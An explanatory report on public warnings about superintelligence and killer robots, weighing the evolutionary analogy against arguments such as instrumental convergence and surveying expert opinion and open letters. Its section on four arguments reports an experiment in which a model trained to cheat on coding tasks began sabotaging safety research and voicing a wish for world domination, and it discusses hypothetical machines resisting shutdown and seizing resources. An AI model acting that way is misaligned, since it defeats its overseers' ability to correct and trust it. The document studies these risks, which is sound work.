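# Warnings about killer robots and superintelligence, and the evolutionary analogy behind them

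## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

From 2014 on, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates publicly warned that very intelligent machines could endanger humanity. Someone new to these warnings is likely to ask why an intelligent machine would want to harm anyone. A pocket calculator has no hostility toward its user, and it is not obvious that a much more capable calculator would develop any.

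A common answer is that evolution produced intelligent animals, many of which, including humans, fight and dominate, so intelligent machines may do the same. Critics reply that intelligence and hostility are separate traits, and that machines did not evolve. Some of the people most worried about artificial intelligence (AI) agree with the critics about this but worry for other reasons. Much of the public argument goes wrong because the two sides use the same few words differently, so this report defines those words first.

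### Capability, motivation and goals

A system's capability is what it can do, and its motivation is whatever its behaviour works towards. A car's satellite navigation is capable of finding a route to almost any address, but the driver chooses the address. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom keeps the two separate by defining intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this definition, a very intelligent system could pursue almost any purpose, a claim Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.

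Describing a machine as motivated does not imply that it has feelings. Bostrom cites the remark that a car "didn't want to start" as an example of how readily people attribute human drives to machines. A chess program works towards winning in the sense that its moves make most sense if we assume it is trying to win. But the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that this goal is narrow, since the program has no conception of what it is, how it came about or how it affects the world outside the game. They would call an AI system selfish in the full sense only if its unconditional goals included its own continued existence, whatever its designers wanted.

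A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people with very different ambitions all do it because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Humans usually have survival as a final goal, but a machine that didn't could still have an instrumental reason to stay in operation.

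### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It would be far better than the best physicists at physics and the best lawyers at law, for example. A calculator is better than any person at long division, but it does not qualify because it can do little else.

In the United States, "superintelligence" has recently acquired an official meaning much looser than the scientific one, which is the sense used in the dispute about dangerous machines. In September 2026 President Donald Trump decided that government documents should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Walker 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). The executive order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines the new term as US law already defined the old one, broadly as a machine-based system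 that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. A service that suggests films seems to fit this definition. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of confusion with the scientific term, and judged that the best current models remain nowhere near what scientists mean by it.

### Two kinds of killer robot

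"Killer robot" also has two meanings in popular use. It can mean an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action, as its user intends. An example is a drone that a soldier launches over a battlefield to pick out vehicles and strike them by itself. The term can also mean a machine that turns on people of its own accord, like HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which attacks its crew to preserve itself.

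Fiction has helped to blur this distinction. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is a military defence system that starts a nuclear war against the species that built it, so it is both a weapon and a rebel. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives a non-military example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). He imagines a chess-playing robot whose operator keeps trying to unplug it. The robot becomes "a killer out of the drive for self-protection" because nothing in its instructions counts against murder.

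The analogy with evolution applies only to machines that turn on people. An autonomous weapon that works as intended carries out a human purpose, so the question of motive is about whoever deployed it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make the same distinction in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American. They expect armed forces to turn AI into weapons and count that among the real risks, but they hold that even in the worst case the robots would stay under human command.

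### How current AI models get their behaviour

Most of the systems now under discussion are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts. Developers then shape the model for use in a stage called post-training. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, human raters or automatic checks score them, and the software adjusts the connections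 to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Developers call the score a "reward", but the method does not require the model to enjoy it.

Developers alternate between training and testing a model until the results look right to them. No engineer writes its behaviour as a list of instructions. Developers can turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser and a memory. An agent takes many steps to complete a task that a user describes in ordinary words.

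A model in training does not feed, flee or mate as an animal does. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, calls training "quite unlike biological evolution". But people decide which models to keep, copy and build on, and one of the arguments below starts from that fact.

### The evolutionary analogy, premise by premise

The analogy has an intuitive starting point, which Boudry and Friederich describe well. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals on Earth, and the fate of many wild species depends on what people decide. Humans owe this position to intelligence, since other animals are stronger and faster. If people ever met a superior intelligence with a human-like appetite for domination and resources, the meeting would probably go badly for them. Written out in steps, the reasoning is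 as follows:

1. Evolution made intelligent animals.
2. Those animals seek dominance.
3. Machines will be intelligent.
4. Therefore, machines will seek dominance.

Critics can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, and mostly they do. The premises show at most that intelligence and dominance-seeking occur together in animals that evolved. The conclusion follows only if intelligence brings dominance-seeking with it wherever it occurs, which the premises don't show. The same form of argument would prove that aeroplanes will build nests, because evolution gave birds wings, birds build nests, and aeroplanes have wings. That argument fails because birds build nests to protect their eggs, and something can have wings without having eggs.

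The psychologist Steven Pinker objects in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributes the occasional despot or serial killer to natural selection acting on one species of primate, and accuses writers of AI disaster stories of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general. Zador and LeCun, writing in *Scientific American*, understand why people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, because intelligence did help our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. They compare intelligence to horns, which are useful in a fight but do not make an animal want to fight. They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection, so nothing gave them a survival instinct. They also question whether intelligent animals seek dominance, citing the cooperative groups of female Asian elephants,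 but their argument does not depend on this.

Bostrom thinks superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, yet he says much the same, which makes the dispute confusing. He writes that an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its young. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island than one with human-like values. Rejecting the analogy therefore removes one reason to expect the machines to seek dominance, but there may be others, so it does not settle whether the machines are safe.

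### Four arguments that are often confused with one another

People have proposed at least four other routes by which a machine might come to act against human beings.

- Machines will be under natural selection. Developers copy some AI systems and abandon others, so whatever traits help a system to get copied will spread. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whose 2023 paper Boudry and Friederich examine, argues that this process meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection and will favour selfish systems.

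- Any goal gives reason for self-protection. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. His short version, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), is that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because a robot that is off plays no chess.

- Training produces unintended goals. Developers reward the behaviour they can observe, and a model may come out of training pursuing something other than what they had in mind. In one case that Anthropic's *The persona selection model* recounts, researchers trained the company's model Claude to cheat on coding tasks, and it also began to sabotage safety research and to express a desire for world domination.

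- Models copy motives from human writing. A system that learns to predict text learns to simulate the characters in it, and these include ambitious and resentful people as well as fictional machines such as HAL and the Terminator. When researchers began an answer for one Claude model with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", which Marks and colleagues trace to a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

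These arguments are easy to confuse because each ends with a machine working against people. But they disagree about where the motive comes from, so the same reply does not answer them all. The reply that machines did not evolve directly challenges Hendrycks, who says that they will. It does not affect Omohundro's argument, in which a robot has no ancestors and needs only a goal and enough intelligence to see what being switched off would mean. Boudry and Friederich, who dispute Hendrycks's argument at length, therefore set Omohundro's self-protection argument aside as separate. The argument about copied motives is less straightforward, because although the model did not evolve, the people who wrote its training text did, and it could acquire evolved human motives from that text.

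The arguments can also overlap in a single case. The cheating experiment is an example of training gone wrong, but Anthropic explains it partly by imitation. On this account, the model has learned from human writing what sort of person cheats, and training it to cheat makes it more likely to act like that sort of person in other ways. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Anthropic leaves open whether training also gives models goals of their own, separate from any character they have learned to simulate.

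### Butler's letter of 1863

The idea that machines might evolve and displace people is almost as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler wrote to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he treats machinery as a new kingdom of life that began with the lever and has developed as far as the steamship. He proposes that usefulness to man has done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals, and he supposes that watches may one day drive clocks to extinction. He then asks what sort of creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answers that people are building their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves and act on their own.

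Butler's machines gain supremacy without wanting to dominate anyone, because more and more people spend their lives tending them. He describes them as free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, and as superior to humans in self-control. Humans become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and Butler expects the machines to treat people kindly, since they depend on people to repair them and build new ones. He nevertheless ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. He later expanded the idea into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines.

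Boudry and Friederich trace a long line of such predictions back to Butler and consider the biology in many of them weak. The predictions often assume that evolution always moves towards greater complexity and intelligence, so machines must come next. But natural selection has no such direction, and spreads whatever traits leave more copies in the environment at the time. For Butler's machines, which traits spread depended almost entirely on what people found useful.

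## What Hawking, Musk and Gates said about superintelligence

About 150 years after Butler's letter, Hawking, Musk and Gates made the displacement of people by machines international news again. Their arguments differed, though reporters usually grouped the three together. Hawking eventually gave a specific reason why a machine might act against people, which did not depend on intelligent animals being aggressive. Musk mostly described people losing control of something they had made. Gates cited only the strength of the machines' intelligence.

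### Hawking's warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article Hawking wrote with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell is a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and Tegmark and Wilczek are physicists. The film *Transcendence* was then in cinemas, and the four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history".

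They argued that superhuman machines are possible because no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Such machines, they wrote, could repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to Irving Good, who put it forward in 1965. They imagined the resulting technology outwitting financial markets, manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people could not understand. In the short term, they wrote, the effects of AI depend on who controls it, but in the long term the effects depend on "whether it can be controlled at all".

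All of this is about capability. The authors did not explain what the machines would be trying to do, or why their aims would conflict with ours. They came closest when they compared the arrival of superintelligence to that of a superior alien civilisation. If such a civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not just leave the lights on and wait. The comparison works as the authors meant it, as a complaint about lack of preparation. But readers will picture aliens as creatures that evolved and have interests of their own, and Bostrom warns against assuming the same of an artificial mind.

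Hawking and his co-authors also complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014), and Tegmark had co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. They were therefore not outside observers, since they were already helping to organise the work they wanted more of, though this does not make them wrong.

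Hawking gave his best-known warning in a BBC interview that December, reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. He was answering a question about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest the words he might want next. He said that such primitive AI had proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said it would "take off on its own" and improve its own design faster and faster. He thought people "couldn't compete, and would be superseded", because biological evolution is slow.

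Hawking used evolution in this answer only as a measure of speed. A machine that can rewrite its own design does not have to wait for generations of offspring, as a species does. He did not claim that machines would acquire an animal's aggression. The words "compete" and "superseded" suggest a struggle between rival species, but they fit equally well with Butler's picture, in which machines displace people without hostility. The interview is too short to show which he had in mind. He answered the question directly ten months later.

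### Hawking and the biologist

In October 2015 Hawking answered questions from Reddit users, and Tegmark (2015) collected the answers about AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. The first question came from a teacher of AI who regularly had what he called "The Terminator Conversation" with his students. He told them that the media exaggerated the danger. In his view, software has no motives or evil morality and only tries, ruthlessly, to optimise a function that people wrote. He thought the real danger was that AI, like any complex code that nobody fully understands, behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. He asked whether this view could be reconciled with Hawking's.

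Hawking largely agreed with him. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", he replied. He said a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. He compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in an area to be flooded for a green hydroelectric project. The person in charge probably doesn't hate ants, but the ants will drown anyway.

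The anthill is a good answer to the objection that machines would have no reason to hate us. The harm requires only a builder with a project, even a worthy one, the power to carry it out, and ants in the way. But the example does not show that a machine would end up with a project that disregards people. People build AI systems and try to choose their goals, which ants never did for the engineer. The anthill shows what would happen if that choice went wrong, and Hawking needed a further argument that it might.

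A biologist then put the evolutionary objection to him. It ran roughly as follows:

1. Hawking seems to assume that AI will behave like a new biological species, competing with us for the same resources.
2. Biological species compete in this way because they have gone through billions of years of selection for high reproduction, which has optimised them to "take over" as much as they can.
3. AI has not gone through this, so there is no reason to think that it would be interested in reproducing at all.

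The biologist did not know what would interest an AI and asked Hawking what he thought. The biologist also asked why the threat should outweigh the benefits of creating "a sort of benevolent God".

Hawking accepted this objection, which Pinker, Zador and LeCun also make. "You're right that we need to avoid the temptation to anthropomorphize", he wrote. An AI that people have designed, as opposed to one that has evolved, "can in principle have any drives or goals". But he cited Omohundro for a different reason to worry. An extremely intelligent AI "will probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources", because both will improve its chances of reaching whatever goal it has. This could cause problems for the people whose resources it takes.

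The researchers who later developed this idea call it instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A later section examines whether it is true. The biologist thought Hawking's prediction of competition for resources depended on biology. Hawking gave up the biological argument but still expected an AI to compete with us, because resources are useful for almost any purpose and not because its ancestors out-reproduced their rivals.

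Hawking replied in nearly the same words to another user, who had asked whether an AI would have the will to survive that organisms evolved over millions of generations, so this was a considered position. He rejected the evolutionary analogy both times people asked him about it, and attributing the analogy to him means disregarding both answers.

But his reply has gaps. The biologist's point was about reproduction, and Hawking answered with survival and resources. A machine could protect itself and gather resources without copying itself. He also did not explain why the danger outweighs the possible benefits, although he told another user that human-level AI was likely to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". His contrast between designed and evolved machines fits today's language models less well than it fitted the machines people imagined in 2015, because developers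 train these models instead of writing their behaviour line by line.

When a recent graduate in AI asked Hawking whether he meant current developments or something distant, he said the latter. He wrote that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust a person who claimed to know. He told another user to watch for the point when an AI becomes better than humans at designing AI, because it could then improve itself without human help. He said its intelligence might eventually exceed ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. Hawking died in 2018, before language models became widely used.

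Hawking told the teacher that the media often misrepresent what people say. This was fair, but he was partly responsible. His sentence about the end of the human race was short and alarming, and he didn't explain how it could happen until a year later, when he wrote about goals and resources in a long list of answers on Reddit.

### Musk's demon

Musk's warnings started at about the same time. On 2 August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". His most quoted remarks came on 24 October, when he took questions at a conference for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He said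 that in the stories, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out. He added that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind.

A demon is malevolent by definition, so the image assumes the hostile motive that critics want explained. But the story is mainly about the man, who overestimates how well he can control the demon. Musk's other remarks suggest that this was the part he cared about. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes him pointing out that the people who built the AI in the *Terminator* films did not expect the outcome they got. He compared this to the Monty Python sketch in which nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. This comes closest to the argument that developers produce goals they did not intend, although Musk did not describe how that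 would happen.

At MIT, Musk also said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that regulators should oversee AI to some extent, perhaps both within countries and internationally, according to the transcript published by CSER, the Cambridge centre whose advisory board he had joined a few months earlier. The press put this more firmly, with Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reporting that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework.

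By January 2015 Musk had pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants on the possible harms of AI. He had also invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain that could think like a person, and told CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye on" the field. Investing in an AI company may suggest that he did not believe his own warning, but someone who thought AI was coming anyway and wanted to influence it might do the same.

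In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. He urged them to regulate it before a disaster happened, and doubted that people would react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He could have meant weapons that someone had sent or machines acting on their own, which would call for quite different laws. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Musk later expected AI systems to be more intelligent than any single human within about a year. Like his early warnings, this forecast leaves out what the machines will be trying to do.

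### Gates's concern

Gates gave a similar warning in January 2015, also on Reddit. When a user asked how great an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, he replied, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," according to the text reprinted in the science magazine Cosmos. He expected that machines would first do many jobs for people without being superintelligent, and thought this should be positive if people managed it well. A few decades later, he said, the intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He said that he agreed with Musk and some others, and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

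In this answer, Gates went straight from intelligence to concern without discussing goals or motives, the step that critics say is missing. He may well have had a mechanism in mind, since nobody sets out a full argument in a few sentences on Reddit, but he did not explain why superintelligence would be dangerous. In the same session he described a Microsoft project for a personal agent that would remember everything and help people find it again, so his concern did not extend to the AI products of the time.

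In July 2023 Gates published an essay titled *The Risks of AI Are Real but Manageable*. He compared AI to earlier inventions such as the car, which people made safer with speed limits and safety standards instead of banning it. The essay deals with risks that were already present or close, such as faked videos and lost jobs. Gates explicitly set aside the question of what would happen if a superintelligent AI established goals of its own, though he acknowledged that society would have to face it. So he was calling the nearer risks manageable, and in the essay he did not withdraw what he said in 2015.

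The warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates were not independent of one another. Musk recommended Bostrom's book, Hawking cited Omohundro, and Gates said he agreed with Musk. Hawking and Musk both advised the Cambridge centre, and both had links to the Future of Life Institute, Hawking as a scientific adviser and Musk as a donor. By repeating the conclusions of a few writers, the three men brought those conclusions to a far larger audience but added little to the evidence for them.

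### The open letters

In January 2015 Hawking and Musk both signed an open letter on research priorities for AI. One of Hawking's questioners quoted a mild passage from it back to him, in which the signatories recommended more research to make capable AI systems "robust and beneficial" and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away, or that machines would never have motives, could still have signed this. The Future of Life Institute organised another letter in July 2015 about autonomous weapons, which are the subject of a separate dispute.

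Two public warnings in 2023, five years after Hawking's death, went further. In March the same institute published a letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Gates did not. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gates signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, but Musk did not. The statement does not explain how AI could cause extinction, so one signatory might have been thinking of a machine with its own goals and another of terrorists using AI to design a virus.

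Musk founded xAI, which develops its own large AI models, in the same year he signed the call for a pause. Three years later, on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Musk publicly replied "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

### Early replies

Some people who worked on AI disagreed with the warnings at once. Eric Horvitz, a senior member of Microsoft's research division, said in an interview a few days before Gates's Reddit session that there had been concerns about losing control of certain kinds of intelligence, but added, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen". The Week's *Bill Gates* summarised this as a belief that AI presented no great risks, which is broader than what Horvitz said. His reason was that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI systems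 to use. This prediction about developers is compatible with Hawking's argument, since Hawking also thought that people could avoid the danger if they did the work early enough, though the two men disagreed about whether people would do it.

Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC he believed people would remain in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". He was optimistic but did not claim to know what would happen. He said a machine more intelligent than us might help us enormously, ignore us, or conceivably destroy us. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, was also less pessimistic than Hawking, according to Ingram, a reporter for the college.

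### Whether it matters that they were not AI researchers

Critics often complained that Hawking, Musk and Gates did no research on AI. This is true, but it matters less where the speaker gave an argument, because anyone can check an argument. Hawking's reply to the biologist is no better or worse for coming from a physicist. Gates's answer contains little except his own judgement, so his lack of research experience matters more. These critics also overlooked Russell, who had co-written an AI textbook and co-wrote the 2014 article.

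By 2026 the complaint was much weaker, because leading AI researchers were issuing very similar warnings. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026), though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, another well-known AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

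Even experts don't always explain why an AI would want to harm us. Hinton, for example, listed several ways an AI could do enormous damage, including new viruses and cyber attacks, and said there were countless other ways it could get rid of us "if it wanted to". The Los Angeles Times reporters were more specific than most of the people they quoted, explaining that AI programs follow goals set by humans but may make dangerous or illegal decisions while pursuing them.

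Public warnings also come from a selected group, because journalists quote people with something striking to say, and people who think that nothing much will happen rarely resign in protest. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of human extinction to the toss of a coin. Another, Neel Nanda, put it at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the sample is not representative. It had approached people through its own contacts, and safety-team staff were over-represented. A third interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI laboratory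 pays her.

Testimony like this shows that some well-informed people are sincerely worried, including people whose employers would probably prefer them to be calm, but it can't show how common the worry is.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest series of surveys of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, the project has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

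In one question, researchers estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which the researchers in each round, taken together, thought there was a 50% chance of this.

| Survey round | Respondents | Year with a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

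Another question asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent in 2023. In the latest round it was 10 per cent, with a mean of 18.3 per cent, according to the Hungarian financial site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

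These figures suggest that some AI researchers worry about AI too, not only outsiders and eccentrics. However, AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers and about one in ten replied, so the respondents may be more or less worried than their colleagues. The survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. Grace maintains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the survey's reliability because they misunderstand it.

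A survey at Harvard University is useful mainly as a warning about how much the choice of respondents can affect surveys of volunteers. The organisers of a public event on AI risk asked their audience an adapted version of the extinction question. The average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap largely to self-selection, since people who attend such events tend to be worried already, and partly to changes in the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

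Even with a perfect sample, the survey would only record opinions. There are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a rate, and the researchers' answers depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every task, the date by which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance was 2042. When it asked about every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 56 years, which the project does not fully understand. After the 2023 round, the survey team cautioned that expert predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". Gizmodo quotes this caution in an article, but the headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, leaves it out, along with the fact that the question also covered severe disempowerment.

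The survey question's main weakness for the dispute about evolution and motives is that it does not cover how the catastrophe would come about. A researcher can answer 10 per cent out of fear that machines will pursue their own goals, or out of a belief that machines will always obey but somebody will order them to do something terrible. The survey therefore does not show how many researchers accept any of the four arguments.

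Field (2025) reports a smaller survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. He questioned 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew various technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the name for the reasoning that Hawking took from Omohundro. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Yet 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI systems.

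So many of those who expect machines to protect themselves apparently do not know the standard argument for it by name. They may know the idea without the label, have worked it out for themselves, or have been thinking of how animals behave. Field did not ask for their reasons, so his figures do not show how widespread the evolutionary analogy is among experts. The opposite view was also common, with 37 per cent agreeing that future AI systems would be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35 per cent agreeing that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly.

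Field found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried, and he suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. It is also unclear whether familiarity causes worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through an AI safety fellowship. He also gave each participant a short text to read, in some cases an excerpt in which Russell explains the danger, and then asked for their opinions again, which had barely changed. Five minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind,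 but one would expect a clearer effect if ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism.

In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI about where they thought the danger lay. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. But most expected the main risks to come from how people use AI and from its effects on society as it spreads. The poll was small and online, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

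## The separate warning about autonomous weapons

The warning about autonomous weapons does not depend on the machine having motives, since people supply the purpose. An army buys the weapon, and an officer decides what to use it against, where it will operate and when to launch it. The weapon then compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, such as the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle, and attacks when the two match.

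The user therefore chooses a kind of target but not the individual one. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone looking for tanks might mistake a tractor for one and destroy it. It could make this mistake whatever its motives, or even if it had none.

Many weapons that people call killer robots are not autonomous. A drone is remotely operated, for example, if a pilot watches a video feed and picks each target. An autonomous weapon also doesn't have to use AI. A landmine is nearly autonomous, since it explodes under whoever steps on it.

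### The letters of 2015 and 2017

On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute presented an open letter against autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,000 researchers had signed it by then, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced a later count of 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other signatories.

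The letter, reprinted in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, makes a mostly economic argument. The signatories wrote that if one major military power pushes ahead with these weapons, the others will almost inevitably follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't need costly materials that are hard to obtain, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They would then reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", a reference to the Soviet assault rifle that spread around the world because it was cheap, simple and reliable.

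This warning has little in common with the one about superintelligence, which is supposed to be dangerous because it is so capable. The letter compares autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov, which has no intelligence. These weapons are dangerous because they would be good enough for the job and cheap enough for almost anyone to own.

The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This would still allow defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and weapons with enough human supervision, though the letter does not specify how much. The signatories objected partly because they feared that AI weapons would tarnish their field and turn the public against its useful products.

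Hawking and Musk both signed. Gates probably did not, since neither the campaigners nor the press named him among the prominent signatories. Some people who reject the takeover scenario also signed. LeCun did so four years before he and Zador wrote that armed forces would turn AI into weapons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett signed too, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Earlier that year, in an essay for the website Edge, Dennett had dismissed the fear of machines taking over and worried instead about people giving too much authority to clueless machines. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell a tractor from a tank would be an example of such a machine.

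A signature on the letter is therefore poor evidence of what someone thinks about superintelligence. Stop Killer Robots noted at the time that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, also signed, along with 21 of his staff.

A second letter, from company founders to the United Nations (UN), followed on 20 August 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reported 116 founders from 26 countries. They wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) that they felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their companies' technology for weapons. They warned of wars faster than people can follow, and of despots, terrorists and hackers. Even when a hacked weapon acts against its owner's wishes, the hostile motive belongs to a person.

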